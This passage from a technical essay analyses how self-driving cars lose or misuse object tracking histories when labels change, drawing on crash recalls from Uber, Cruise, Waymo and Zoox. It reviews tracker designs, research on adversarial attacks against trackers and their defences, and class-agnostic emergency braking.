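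Time limits that work for traffic, such as the one or two seconds in the University of Alberta's roadside tracker, may be too short for someone who has fallen beside a stationary vehicle. A car may have driven away by then, but the person may remain there for minutes, so their last measured position stays useful for much longer. Failing to detect them again is weak evidence that they have left, especially if they are lying where sensor coverage is poor.

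Zoox updated 270 vehicles. heise's *Amazon subsidiary Zoox* quotes the company as saying that the update improved "perception tracking" and further prevented the vehicle from moving when a vulnerable road user was nearby. The update thus seems to have addressed both the failure to keep track of the person and the decision to drive off.

### When the car keeps the history but misjudges the motion

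Cruise had an almost opposite problem on March 23, 2023, when one of its driverless cars hit the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco after the bus pulled out of a stop in front of it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the system first detected both sections of the bus. The rear section then hid the front one, and the bus slowed down. The software assumed that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it, so the car braked too late.

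The system had kept information about the front section after losing sight of it, which is often right. But it mistakenly gave an outdated prediction for that hidden section more weight than its current view of the rear section.

Suppose the bus was travelling at 5 metres per second and slowed by 2 metres per second every second. After two seconds, its rear would be 4 metres behind the position predicted from its original speed. The car's sensors could measure that difference directly. Keeping more history would have solved the problem only if the software also used new measurements to correct its old assumptions.

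Cruise traced the fault to a software release from January 12, 2023, and installed a correction on all its vehicles two days after the crash. It reported no other collisions from the same cause. The filing doesn't mention a changed label or a discarded track.

Waymo's two collisions with a towed pickup truck also point to a faulty model of motion. On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling the pickup backwards. The tow truck was in the central turn lane, but the pickup was at an angle and extended into the lane to the right. A Waymo car in that lane hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo car carried passengers, and nobody was injured.

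Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, which led the system to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. The company's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), adds that the pickup's rearmost wheels were turned, so it stayed at an angle to the tow truck.

Neither document gives the path that the software predicted, but a calculation shows how a model of normal driving could fail. If the pickup was moving at 10 metres per second with its body at 15 degrees to the road, a model that assumed it would travel along the line of its body would predict a sideways movement of about 7.8 metres in three seconds, roughly two lanes. The pickup was actually moving straight down the road, as its past positions would have shown, so a system that gave those positions more weight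 than the angle of the body could have forecast its path better.

Two cars made the same mistake with the same object within minutes, which makes a chance tracking failure unlikely and suggests that the software consistently misunderstood the object. An unusual object could also cause repeated label changes, but neither document reports any. On the available evidence, it is more likely that the software had the wrong model of the object throughout than that it discarded the object's history.

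Zoox reported another forecasting error after a robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas on April 8, 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), the fault occurs when the robotaxi is travelling above 40 mph and another vehicle creeps out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane, then stops. The software could predict too confidently that the other vehicle would continue into the lane, and plan the robotaxi's path accordingly. This resembles the bus case more than Tempe because the system seems to have predicted that earlier movement would continue after it had ended. The filing does not describe any loss of history.

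Two Waymo recalls from 2026 concern different faults. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* covers cars that might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* covers cars that might enter freeway construction zones at speed.

The table treats the two parts of the Cruise pedestrian crash separately because the lost track had different effects before and after the impact.

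| Case | Did the label change? | Was history lost? | Did lost history delay or spoil the response? | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Yes, repeatedly | Yes, the forecast stopped using it after each label change | Probably, together with the rules about goals | Strong on the mechanism: independent investigation with a detailed log. No test isolated the effect of the label rule |
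| Cruise, pedestrian, before impact, 2023 | Apparently, during intermittent classification | Yes, the system dropped her track | Possibly, by up to half a second, but the car had also failed to react while it was still tracking her | Moderate: detailed but redacted report commissioned by Cruise |
| Cruise, pedestrian, after impact, 2023 | The label had no effect on the response | Yes, the system had no accurate track of her | Yes, it contributed to the decision to pull over | Moderate: same report, with a clear explanation of the decision |
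| Zoox, scooter rider, 2025 | None reported | Yes, the filing describes a loss of tracking | Yes, the vehicle began to move | Limited: short company filing |
| Cruise, articulated bus, 2023 | None reported | No, the system relied on an outdated prediction | No, the outdated prediction delayed braking | Moderate: company filing with a specific mechanism |
| Waymo, towed pickup, 2023 | None reported | None reported | No sign of this; the motion forecast was wrong | Limited: company filing and blog post, without the predicted path |
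| Zoox, Las Vegas, 2025 | None reported | None reported | No sign of this; the forecast was overconfident | Limited: short company filing |

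## Keeping one history while the label stays uncertain

After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions even when its label changed. The simplest designs from other engineers stop a label change from breaking an object's track. The most thorough never commit to one label, and use the object's movement as evidence of what it is.

### Matching first and labelling afterwards

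A tracker can match detections to tracks without requiring their labels to agree. *Towards Generalizable Multi-Object Tracking*, the 2024 paper with the example of the mislabelled bus, presents a tracker called GeneralTrack that does this. After matching, GeneralTrack takes the most frequent label in each track as the object's true class. It treats any other label in the track as an error and overwrites it.

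The researchers measured the effect of these steps on BDD100K, a public collection of driving video.

| Class | Identity switches before the change | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Rider | 52 | 44.2% |
| Bus | 70 | 35.7% |
| Motorcycle | 11 | 27.3% |
| Truck | 219 | 12.3% |
| Car | 6,018 | 1.6% |
| Pedestrian | 2,236 | 1.2% |
| Bicycle | 144 | 0.7% |
| All classes | 8,750 | 2.8% |

Riders and buses improved most, though their numbers were small. Riders went from 52 switches to 29. Over all classes, the change removed roughly 250 switches out of 8,750, which suggests that conflicting labels caused only a small share of this tracker's broken identities. The 250 is a net figure, because matching without regard to class can also create wrong matches. Pedestrians and bicycles, the classes closest to a woman pushing a bicycle, hardly improved. But the pedestrian result averages over thousands of ordinary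 pedestrians, so it is weak evidence about the rare one whose label keeps changing.

Overwriting labels reduced identity switches for trucks, but it also lowered their score for consistent identity by 1.1 points and their score for overall accuracy by 1.5, perhaps because some trucks had the wrong label for most of their time in view.

In another test, the researchers trained the matching network only on cars and then ran it on every class. HOTA, a score out of 100 that combines finding objects with keeping their identities, fell from 62.1 to 61.8 for buses and from 50.4 to 48.9 for pedestrians. Identity switches for pedestrians rose by about a quarter. Much of what the network learns about matching therefore applies to all classes.

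Labels can still help a tracker. Most Kalman-filter trackers assume the same noise for every class. *CANMOT* (Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram, 2026) gave each class its own noise settings and substantially reduced identity switches on nuScenes, another driving dataset. *NOVA* (2026) instead replaces hand-written similarity rules for each category with a network that estimates from a track's past whether a detection continues it.

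These designs are compatible if the label only adjusts the tracker's estimate of how far an object has moved. The tracker can then use the larger estimate while the class is uncertain, so that a label change never rules out a match.

### How long a vote takes

A majority vote makes labels steadier but slower to change. If the tracker counts every label since the track began, corrections take longer as the track gets older. For example, after the detector has labeled someone "other" for two seconds, it must label them a pedestrian for slightly more than two seconds before the vote changes.

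A short voting window avoids this delay but leaves most errors in place. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* reports that 2.1% of the road users and other objects in the Lyft data changed their most likely label while in view. Most of these switched between "unknown" and a known class, but about 14,500 switched from one known class to another. The researchers' majority vote over five frames, or half a second, corrected only 1 to 3% of the cases, evidently because most of the wrong labels lasted too long to be outvoted.

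A tracker can also require sustained evidence before it replaces a label. The traffic-sign software in *Beyond Benchmarks* did this and cut label changes by about two-thirds. The requirement has the same drawback, because it makes a wrong first label as hard to replace as a correct one.

Judging by the Tempe log, a steady label alone would have achieved little. Suppose the lidar reported ten times per second, and the label was "vehicle" for half of the period when it alternated and "other" for the other half. A vote over the whole track would then have settled on "other" early and predicted that the object would stay still. "Bicycle" would have overtaken "other" only about 0.4 seconds before impact. No vote could have produced "pedestrian", because the classifier never reported that label.

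Voting can therefore supplement the stored positions but not replace them. It keeps the forecast from jumping between two sets of assumptions, but it can't produce a forecast that neither set would lead to.

### Estimating motion and class together

An object's movement is also evidence of its class. If an object labeled a parked car starts moving sideways at walking pace, it is not a car, because a car's wheels don't roll sideways. A system can use such evidence only if it still has the object's past positions when it reconsiders the label.

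Radecki, Campbell and Matzen (2016), in *All Weather Perception*, built a tracker for Cornell University's self-driving car that estimates associations, motion and class together. They split the problem into three factors:

p(A, O, C | Z) = p(A | Z) × p(O | Z, A) × p(C | Z, A, O).

Here Z is all the measurements so far, A is the assignment of measurements to objects, O is the objects' positions and velocities, and C is their classes. The first factor is the probability of each assignment. The second is the probability of the objects' positions and velocities given that assignment, and the third is the probability of their classes given both.

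For every object, the tracker runs one Kalman filter per class. The pedestrian filter allows equal acceleration in all directions. The filters for cars, buses and cyclists move the object along its heading and allow its speed and heading to vary. When a new position arrives, every filter receives it, and Bayes' rule updates the probability of each class:

new p(c) = p(z | c) × old p(c) / Σ [p(z | j) × old p(j)],

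where z is the new measurement and the sum runs over all classes j. The term p(z | c) is large if the filter for class c predicted the new position well. If the filters are equally uncertain, it is proportional to exp(−d²/2), where d is the Mahalanobis distance between the prediction and the measurement, the same quantity that trackers use to reject implausible matches.

Suppose the software gives the object at the kerb a 90% chance of being a car and a 10% chance of being a pedestrian. The object then moves sideways, and its new position is three typical errors from the car filter's prediction and one from the pedestrian filter's. This measurement is exp((9 − 1)/2), or about 55, times more likely for a pedestrian than for a car, so the odds change from nine to one for a car to about six to one for a pedestrian. A camera that recognizes a person can shift the same odds through p(z | c). The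 pedestrian filter then gets more weight in the forecast, so the label also affects the predicted motion.

In this design, a change in the most likely class cannot erase the object's history. The pedestrian filter has received every position since the track began, including those from when "car" was most likely, so it already has a velocity estimate when the system starts to rely on it. The design needs several filters per object instead of one. Radecki and colleagues ran their filters in real time on an ordinary desktop processor, with eight alternative versions of the whole scene, although their camera detector was too slow to run live.

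They also tested how well the filters could identify an object from its positions alone. They recorded tracks from a pedestrian, a cyclist, a car and a bus using a hand-held GPS unit with a typical error of 1.1 metres. From 50 positions taken one second apart, the filters identified pedestrians every time, cars and buses 99% of the time, and cyclists only 50% of the time, most often mistaking the rest for pedestrians.

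A car rarely has 50 seconds to observe a hazard, and the researchers removed the stretches in which the objects hardly moved, so motion alone is likely to be slow to reveal an object's class. Motion is also weakest at distinguishing a person pushing a bicycle from a cyclist, which was the distinction that mattered in Tempe. A person who pushes a bicycle across a road moves in the direction the bicycle is pointing, as a slow cyclist would. Herzberg's motion was strong evidence against a bicycle following the lane, but only weak evidence against a bicycle in general. The system would have had to use her motion to estimate her goal as well as her class.

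The researchers also staged encounters at an intersection with one car and two pedestrians. In sunny weather, the full system tracked these road users 99.8% of the time. It classified them correctly 87.5% of the time and hardly ever confused pedestrians with cars, so for about one-eighth of the time it was tracking an object it had not yet classified. The scenes were simple and the objects widely spaced, but the results show that a tracker can follow an object without first classifying it.

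When a system updates class probabilities with Bayes' rule, a few bad measurements can push the probability of the true class so close to zero that the computer rounds it to zero. No later evidence can then raise it, because the rule multiplies by the old value. Radecki and colleagues prevented this by keeping every probability slightly above zero and below one. A lower limit closer to zero makes recovery slower. If each frame favours "pedestrian" by three to one, the probability of "pedestrian" passes one-half after five frames from a lower limit of 0.01, but after 13 from a lower limit of one in a million.

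The rule can also count the same evidence repeatedly. If a partial view makes a woman look like a vehicle, it will probably do so again a tenth of a second later. Ten such frames, each favouring "vehicle" by two to one, would produce odds of about 1,000 to one if the software treated them as independent. The long-lasting errors in the Lyft data suggest that consecutive frames are not independent. A designer can give less weight to similar consecutive frames, or gradually reduce the weight of old evidence. Radecki and colleagues suggest the second approach for properties that change over time, such as whether a car is parked.

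The idea came to driving from radar and surveillance, where the field is called joint tracking and classification. *Multi-target Joint Detection, Tracking and Classification Based on Generalized Bayesian Risk* (2018) cites work from 2004 on classifying targets by their motion. *Object Recognition and Identification Using ESM Data* (2016), which concerns sensors that detect a target's radio emissions, gives each class its own set of motion models and its own group of filters.

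In a later version, *Multi-target Joint Tracking and Classification Using the Trajectory PHD Filter*, Wei, Zhang and Yi (2021) kept several class hypotheses for each target and judged them by its motion. In simulation, this method identified the targets' classes, and it estimated their paths more accurately than the ordinary version of the filter did. Qin (2018), in *Joint Target Detection, Tracking and Classification with Forward-Backward PHD Smoothing*, reduced a combined measure of errors in the targets' positions and number by up to 40% compared with an earlier joint method. However, Qin's method uses later measurements to improve past estimates, and a car that has to brake can't wait for those measurements.

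### Forecasting over every label

Keeping several labels helps only if the forecast uses them. Suppose the software gives an object a 0.5 chance of being a vehicle, 0.3 of being "other" and 0.2 of being a pedestrian. A vehicle there would almost certainly stay in its own lane, so its chance of a collision is 0.02. The chance is 0.3 for an unknown object and 0.8 for a pedestrian, who would probably keep walking across. The overall chance is

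0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.26.

A system that uses only the top label reports 0.02, one-thirteenth as much. Most of the danger comes from the least likely label, which that system ignores.

Averaging also prevents a jump in risk when the top two labels swap places. Suppose the probability of "vehicle" falls from 0.41 to 0.39 and that of "other" rises from 0.39 to 0.41, while "pedestrian" stays at 0.2. The risk based on the top label alone rises from 0.02 to 0.3, while the average stays at about 0.29.

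The calculation has to average the risks rather than the paths. Averaging the path of a car that continues along its lane with the path of a pedestrian who crosses would produce a diagonal path that neither would take.

Motion can then refine the estimate. Suppose the object moves sideways, which has a probability of 0.1 for a vehicle, 0.3 for an unknown object and 0.8 for a pedestrian. Bayes' rule updates the original probabilities of these types to 0.17, 0.30 and 0.53 respectively, and the overall collision chance doubles to 0.52.

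*Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* applies the same idea in a learned predictor called HAICU. For every past moment, the network receives the object's position, velocity and acceleration and the probability of every class, so it can learn how uncertain labels relate to later movement. All objects share one simple motion model that allows movement in any direction, because a model of wheeled motion would restrict pedestrians too much. The researchers report that HAICU predicted significantly better than existing methods when the class was uncertain, without losing accuracy overall.

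The method needs probabilities that reflect how uncertain the label is, and the Lyft data lacked them. Even when labels changed, the top class had more than 90% probability on average. With 0.98 for "vehicle" and 0.01 for each of the others, the overall risk in the example falls to 0.03, barely more than the risk from the top label alone. The researchers expected HAICU to do no better on the Lyft data than a version that received one definite label.

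They therefore recorded 1,637 scenes in Tokyo with a perception system that reported its uncertainty without filtering. Its classifier ranked the correct label first 96.8% of the time and in the top three 99.2% of the time. In three-quarters of its errors, the correct label ranked second or third, and a system that passed on only the top label would have discarded it.

Averaging also works only if the forecast for at least one label allows for the object's actual path, and in Tempe none of the forecasts did.

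### When the kept history belongs to something else

The main objection to all these repairs is that a track can jump to another road user and give it a false velocity. A tracker that ignores labels has one less safeguard against this. In experiments by Trabelsi and colleagues, even rare identity swaps made forecasts worse than having no tracks at all.

Labels can prevent only some association errors, however. *NOVA* attributes these errors mainly to nearby objects with similar shapes and motion. Two pedestrians who pass each other have the same label, so matching only within a class would not keep their tracks apart.

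Tracks that have gone without detections for a while are especially likely to take over another object. He, Fu and Wang (2023), in *3D Multi-Object Tracking Based on Uncertainty-Guided Data Association*, trace this to the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a detection is from a track relative to the track's expected error. Suppose a well-observed track with an expected error of 0.3 metres is 0.8 metres from a new detection, while a track unseen for a second has an expected error of 1.5 metres and is 3 metres away. Their Mahalanobis distances are 2.7 and 2, so the detection is matched to the stale track, although that track is almost four times as far away. He and colleagues use a different measure of similarity and add each track's uncertainty as a penalty when scoring matches, which gives well-observed tracks priority.

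When people overlap heavily in the image, the tracker in *FC-Track* (Ju, Zhao and Namiki, 2026) stops updating its record of what each person looks like, so that one person's appearance does not contaminate the other's record. It then compares the appearances within each overlapping pair and corrects the match if it has swapped their identities. This prevents a brief mix-up from becoming permanent, and *FC-Track* reports substantially fewer long-term identity switches than other live trackers.

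Sometimes a label changes because the object itself has changed, with no second object involved. When a cyclist dismounts and starts to push, the earlier positions still belong to the same person, but the earlier speed no longer predicts the next few seconds. The tracker should keep the positions and widen its uncertainty about the velocity. If the rider then walks away from the bicycle, the track should split into two, and the tracker should expect only the bicycle to stay where it is. When someone gets out of a car, that person is a new object and needs a new track without the car's past, because the car has not changed class, as Radecki and colleagues note.

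A reset is right when the evidence indicates that the old positions came from something else. How strongly a label change supports this depends on how often the object's label normally changes. Suppose a track jumps to a different kind of object in 0.5% of frames, and the label changes in 80% of those jumps. If this object's label also changes in 20% of frames without a jump, the chance that the track has moved to something else after a label change is only 2%. If its label changes in only 1% of frames without a jump, the chance is 29%. A system should therefore investigate a change that follows a long stable period, but give very little weight to the tenth change in two seconds.

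Position can help show whether a track has jumped to a neighbouring object. If the new detection is also three typical errors from where the track should be, and exactly where the neighbour would be, that position is about 90 times likelier if the detection came from the neighbour. For the object with the unstable label, this raises the chance of a jump from 2% to 64%. A sudden change in size or appearance, or an acceleration that no road user could achieve, would be further evidence of a jump. A reasonable rule is to require at least one such sign besides the label before discarding any history.

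Even then, the tracker can keep both explanations for a few frames, that the track continues and that a new object has appeared, and drop whichever fits the next measurements badly. The eight versions of the scene in the Cornell tracker serve this purpose. Radecki and colleagues compared smaller numbers of versions with a run that used 50, on a busy drive through the campus and nearby streets with an average of 66 tracked objects. The number of objects typically differed from that in the 50-version run by 4.4 with one version, 3.8 with eight and 3.2 with 20, so adding versions reduced the difference slowly.

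If a reset is unavoidable, the new track should record that its velocity is unknown. He and colleagues start new tracks at zero velocity, as many trackers do, but attach an uncertainty calculated from training data. A forecast that uses both the zero velocity and its uncertainty will allow for the possibility that the person is walking.

All this depends on trackers estimating their errors correctly, but Osterburg and colleagues found severe overconfidence in standard Kalman trackers. A tracker that understates its errors will detect jumps where there are none and break good tracks. It will also be overconfident in a velocity it inherited by mistake.

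### Attacks on a tracker's memory

An attacker can also exploit the object histories a driving system keeps. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) showed that false detections in a few frames could give an existing track the wrong velocity and separate it from its object. With the settings they tested, the tracker could keep the false track for two seconds after the interference ended, and the real object could be missing from its output for a fifth of a second.

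When they manipulated three consecutive frames, the attack succeeded nearly every time, while an attack aimed only at the detector succeeded at most 25% of the time. They tested it digitally on 20 hand-picked video clips, so they did not establish how often it would work on a road. They offered no specific defence, but recommended that researchers judge attacks and defences by their effect on the whole tracking process rather than on detection alone.

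Their results also show that memory makes attacks on the detector alone much harder. To make an object vanish from the same tracker by hiding it from the detector, an attacker would have to succeed for at least 60 frames in a row. The system is still vulnerable to attacks that target the tracker.

*Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that makes trackers swap the histories of two people whose paths cross. It deliberately causes the wrongly inherited history described in the previous section. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time by altering about four frames on average, and the swap could last until the end of the video.

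Newer, query-based trackers may be more exposed. In these trackers, a neural network carries a learned description of each object from frame to frame, instead of matching new boxes to stored tracks. In *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked five such trackers on pedestrian videos. In the worst cases, altering single frames lowered HOTA by about 30 points and multiplied identity switches by more than ten. In one example, the tracker lost everyone in view and did not begin to form new tracks until 15 frames after the attack.

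An older attack on detectors did almost as much damage in some of these tests. On the less crowded videos, it reduced the score of one tracker with a long-term memory from 67.4 to 42.4, compared with 41.4 under the new attack. On the more crowded ones, the tracker's score fell from 69.6 to 62.5 under the older attack and to 37.7 under the new one. The researchers assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the tracker and simulated the camera interference without trying it on real equipment.

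Bouzidi and colleagues argue that conventional trackers contain such damage better because they match detections again in every frame, which works as an implicit reset. This is a serious argument for limiting memory, but the earlier attacks by Jia and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues weaken it. Both caused lasting errors in trackers that match frame by frame, because those trackers also store velocities and identities.

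Simple defences gave uneven protection. Bouzidi and colleagues tried blurring the images, adding noise and varying the colours before the tracker received them. Against an attack that floods the tracker with false objects, these defences raised the score of the tracker with long-term memory from 41 to about 63, close to its normal 67. Against an attack that corrupts the stored descriptions, they raised the same tracker's score only to 57. Another tracker barely improved under that attack, from 45.9 to 46.4 at best, compared with 58.6 normally.

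Other defences use an object's history to check its label. *That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, trains a network to guess an object's class from the sequence of its bounding boxes alone. If the guess disagrees with the detector's label, the system raises an alarm. It detected up to 99% of attacks by people unaware of the defence and 85.6% of those designed to evade it. In simulation, adding information such as the car's own speed raised detection of the evasive attacks to 99%. In trials with real equipment, the system detected 43 of 45 attacks.

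Up to 5% of ordinary objects also triggered the alarm. At the 5% rate, if one object in 10,000 were under attack, there would be about 500 false alarms for every real one. An alarm is therefore a reason to doubt the label and allow for other classes, but it is too weak a reason to delete the track.

Related defences also look for inconsistencies. In *VOGUES*, Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) report that attackers trying to evade their system needed disturbances 30 times stronger than those used in earlier attacks on tracking. *PhySense*, by Yu, Li and colleagues, combines several kinds of reasoning to detect false labels.

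Checking an object's label against its movement requires an unbroken record of that movement. In Uber's Tempe software, an attacker could have removed an object's past from the forecast by forcing a single change of label, without corrupting the tracker.

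## Braking for an object before knowing what it is

Keeping an object's history improves the planner's forecast, but some dangers require little forecasting. If something solid is in the car's lane and the gap is closing, the car has to slow down whether the object is a bicycle, a mattress or a person. A class-agnostic hazard response therefore bases the decision to slow on which space the object occupies, how it moves relative to the car and how soon the two would meet. The label only refines the response, for example by leaving more room around a child. Cruise's car did something similar in San Francisco when it braked for "occupied space" that it had not reliably labelled.

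### Time to collision

Time to collision is the time until the car and the object would touch if both kept moving as they are now. For an object straight ahead, this time is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 20.1 metres per second (45 mph) towards a stationary object 50 metres away has a time to collision of 2.5 seconds.

The simplest rule is to act when this time falls below a fixed limit. *Time-to-Collision Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance Using Pretrained Vision Models for Robots* (2026) sets the limit at one second for Spot, a four-legged robot that usually walks at about one metre per second. That gives the robot a metre in which to dodge. A fixed limit suits a car less well, because a faster car needs more time to stop. Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026), in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, use a distance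 that grows with speed:

emergency distance = vτ + v²/(2a) + b,

where v is the car's speed, τ the delay before the brakes act, a the available deceleration and b a safety margin. The table assumes a delay of 0.3 seconds, a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared and a margin of 2 metres.

| Speed | Emergency distance | Time to collision with a stationary object at that distance |
|---|---|---|
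| 22 mph | 12 m | 1.2 s |
| 45 mph | 37 m | 1.8 s |
| 70 mph | 81 m | 2.6 s |

A car can brake hard for any object that is within the emergency distance and will be in the car's path when the car arrives. This rule uses the object's velocity but not its label. Suppose the path is 2 metres wide and a pedestrian is half a metre wide, so that they overlap when her centre is within 1.25 metres of the path's centre. She is 4 metres to the left of the path's centre, walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second, and the car is three seconds away. She will have walked 4.2 metres by the time the car arrives, which puts her 0.2 metres past the centre. If the software has recorded her velocity as zero, the rule predicts that she will still be 4 metres from the centre, and the car will not brake for her.

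A rule that used only Herzberg's position would react when she stepped into the car's path, about two seconds later. The car would then have one second left. At 45 mph it would hit her at about 31 mph, while at 22 mph it would just stop in time. Ignoring motion is therefore tolerable in a car park but not on a road like the one in Tempe. Herzberg entered the car's lane too late for it to stop within Uber's braking limits, so a position-only rule would have made the crash less severe, but the car could have stopped in time only if the system had used her sideways velocity.

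### Occupancy grids and occupancy flow

An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into cells and estimates whether something fills each one. A laser pulse that returns from 30 metres away is evidence that the cell at 30 metres is full and that the cells between it and the car are empty. The software combines this evidence over successive scans, and the planner checks the cells along its intended path. Newer systems use a neural network to fill in the grid from camera images. Occupancy flow adds a velocity to each cell, so the software can estimate motion without first drawing a box around an object and matching it to a track.

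*SelectOccFlow* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that converts camera images into a grid of 200 by 200 by 16 cells, each 0.4 metres across. The network retrieves stored grids from earlier frames, corrects them for the car's own movement, and predicts what fills each cell and how fast it is moving horizontally. On OpenOcc, a benchmark built from the nuScenes driving recordings, its average velocity error was 0.394 metres per second, compared with 0.431 for the best earlier method. The network keeps no tracks, but history still helps it, since a version without the stored grids had an error of 0.489.

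A velocity error of 0.39 metres per second grows to a position error of 1.2 metres over three seconds, which is small enough to show that a pedestrian is crossing. But the benchmark measures velocity error only in cells that the network correctly detected, so a missed pedestrian doesn't add to the error. Velocity also has only a tenth of the weight in the combined score, which was 44.9 out of 100. On artificially degraded images, the combined score averaged 28.1, with 21.1 for darkness and 12.7 for snow.

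*SelfOccFlow* (2026) trains a similar network without human labels for motion. It reduced the velocity error by 7.7% compared with an earlier method, LetOccFlow. Wang and colleagues list an error of 1.45 metres per second for one version of LetOccFlow, which is about walking speed. Reducing that error by 7.7% would still leave the method too inaccurate for pedestrians.

These grids are not fully class-agnostic either. The network of Wang and colleagues predicts a class for each cell and uses it to decide how to search the history. For occupied cells that probably belong to something movable, it searches neighbouring positions in three earlier frames, so it can follow a moving object. For other occupied cells, it checks only the same position in up to 16 earlier frames. If it misclassified a pedestrian as a bush, it could search earlier frames only at her current position and miss where she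 had been. The researchers did not test this case, but it shows how a label can affect access to an object's history even in a system that does not keep tracks.

The network also does worst on objects outside its named categories. On another benchmark, Occ3D-nus, its predictions overlapped the real objects by 55.4% for cars, 32.4% for pedestrians and 15.1% for "others". These scores understate its usefulness for braking, because a cell correctly marked as full still counts as an error if its label is wrong.

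### Detectors for unknown objects

An ordinary segmentation network has to give every lidar point one of the labels it learned in training, even if the point belongs to a fallen ladder. A detector for unknown objects adds a score for how unfamiliar each point looks. The simplest method is to flag points that the network can't confidently assign to any known class. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) describes LIDO, which instead learns a typical pattern for each known class and looks for points that fit none of them. LIDO needs no examples of unknown objects.

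Realistic test data are recent. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, published lidar and camera sequences of unexpected objects on real roads. Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026), in *DriveOSS*, added data from night, rain and snow. The 12,661 lidar frames in *DriveOSS* include shopping carts, ladders and cardboard boxes, alongside 19 known classes.

LIDO had the best balance of results on the new data, but to catch 95% of the points on unknown objects, it had to flag 32.66% of ordinary points. The other methods flagged 46% to 100%. When Yan and colleagues fixed LIDO's threshold in advance on separate recordings, its flagged points overlapped the real unknown objects by only 1.07%. That is roughly 90 errors for every correctly flagged point, mostly because points on unknown objects are so rare, averaging about 300 per test frame.

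The test measures whether an object is unfamiliar, while braking depends on whether something solid is there. A parked van that the detector wrongly calls unknown is still a correctly located obstacle, though a car that braked for every flagged point would be useless. *Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World* (2025) is closer to what braking requires, since it tries to locate objects by their intrinsic properties without naming them. *LOC* (2025), which presents a learned occupancy method, argues that detecting unknown classes matters more in driving than detailed classification.

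Uber's lidar detected Herzberg, but the software assumed that anything labelled "other" would stay still, so better detection of unknown objects would not have fixed the Tempe fault. The DriveOSS tests use one frame at a time, so they can't show whether a detector would supply the missing information about motion.

### Worst-case motion bounds

The software can calculate everywhere an unlabelled object could go, instead of predicting one path for it. Pan and colleagues describe a system by Pek and colleagues that follows a planned path only while it still has a fallback that avoids a collision wherever other road users could go.

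Suppose a pedestrian can run at up to 3 metres per second and change speed by 1.5 metres per second each second. At 45 mph, the car has to decide 1.8 seconds before it would reach her whether to brake. The table shows how close she must be to the centre of the car's path for a collision to be possible.

| Her measured motion | Distance within which she could be in the way |
|---|---|
| No measurement | 6.7 m |
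| Walking towards the path at 1.4 m/s | 5.8 m |
| Standing still | 3.7 m |
| Walking away at 1.4 m/s | 1.2 m |

Losing her history makes this design more cautious, which is much safer than assuming that she was stationary, as Uber's software did. But without measured velocities, the car would have to brake for almost everyone on a nearby pavement. The label also matters, because the first distance grows from 6.7 to about 19 metres if the object could be a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second. Strict bounds for objects with neither a label nor a history would bring a car to a halt in most city streets, so it is more practical to use them to slow the car down than to trigger emergency braking.

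### A separate emergency-braking channel

A second system with its own sensor and its own control of the brakes can catch hazards that the main system mislabels. Pan and colleagues developed one for a test vehicle at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich. It works in four steps:

1. It takes the planned path from the main system and marks out a corridor, the area that the car's body will sweep before it can stop.
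2. It discards all lidar points outside that corridor.
3. It groups neighbouring points into objects and matches them between scans by position, without classifying them.
4. It brakes for a new object that stays in the emergency zone for two scans, or at once if the object is close and blocks enough of the corridor. After it has a stable track, it brakes if the object will still be in the corridor when the car arrives and the time left for braking has almost run out.

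The corridor's shape matters because a simpler four-sided zone can detect an obstacle too late. In simulated drives past an obstacle at the edge of the path, on curves and straight roads, this happened in 36.1% of the trials with the four-sided zone, while the corridor prevented every collision.

The researchers also simulated 200,000 encounters with a small object crossing the road, at car speeds of up to 19 mph. Without braking, 128,503 would have ended in a collision. In 73% of those, the car could not have avoided the object even by braking at the first scan that showed it in the corridor. Even at low speed, a car that ignores objects until they enter its path would brake too late to avoid many of them.

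The system commanded braking in 75.8% of the 34,663 avoidable collisions, but this figure doesn't measure how many collisions it avoided. The average command came 0.35 seconds before the car would have hit the object, and the simulated brakes took 0.2 seconds to respond. The system did much better when a vehicle ahead braked, missing only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. Pan and colleagues treat the system as a last resort for sudden intrusions and expect the main system to handle anything visible for longer.

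Because this tracker uses no labels, a label change cannot reset its history. A broken track still restarts its counts of dangerous scans.

The backup also depends partly on the main system. If the main system plans a bad path, the backup monitors the wrong area. In Tempe, Uber's planner briefly plotted a path to the right of Herzberg, and a corridor based on that path would have shifted with it.

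Even a small shared weakness removes much of the benefit of a backup. Suppose the main system misses one hazard in 1,000 and the backup misses one in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss one hazard in 100,000. If one in ten of the main system's misses has a cause that also makes the backup miss, such as fog in front of both lidars, both miss about one in 9,200. A backup also provides no benefit when it is switched off, as Volvo's was in Tempe.

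### Stationary vehicles at highway speed

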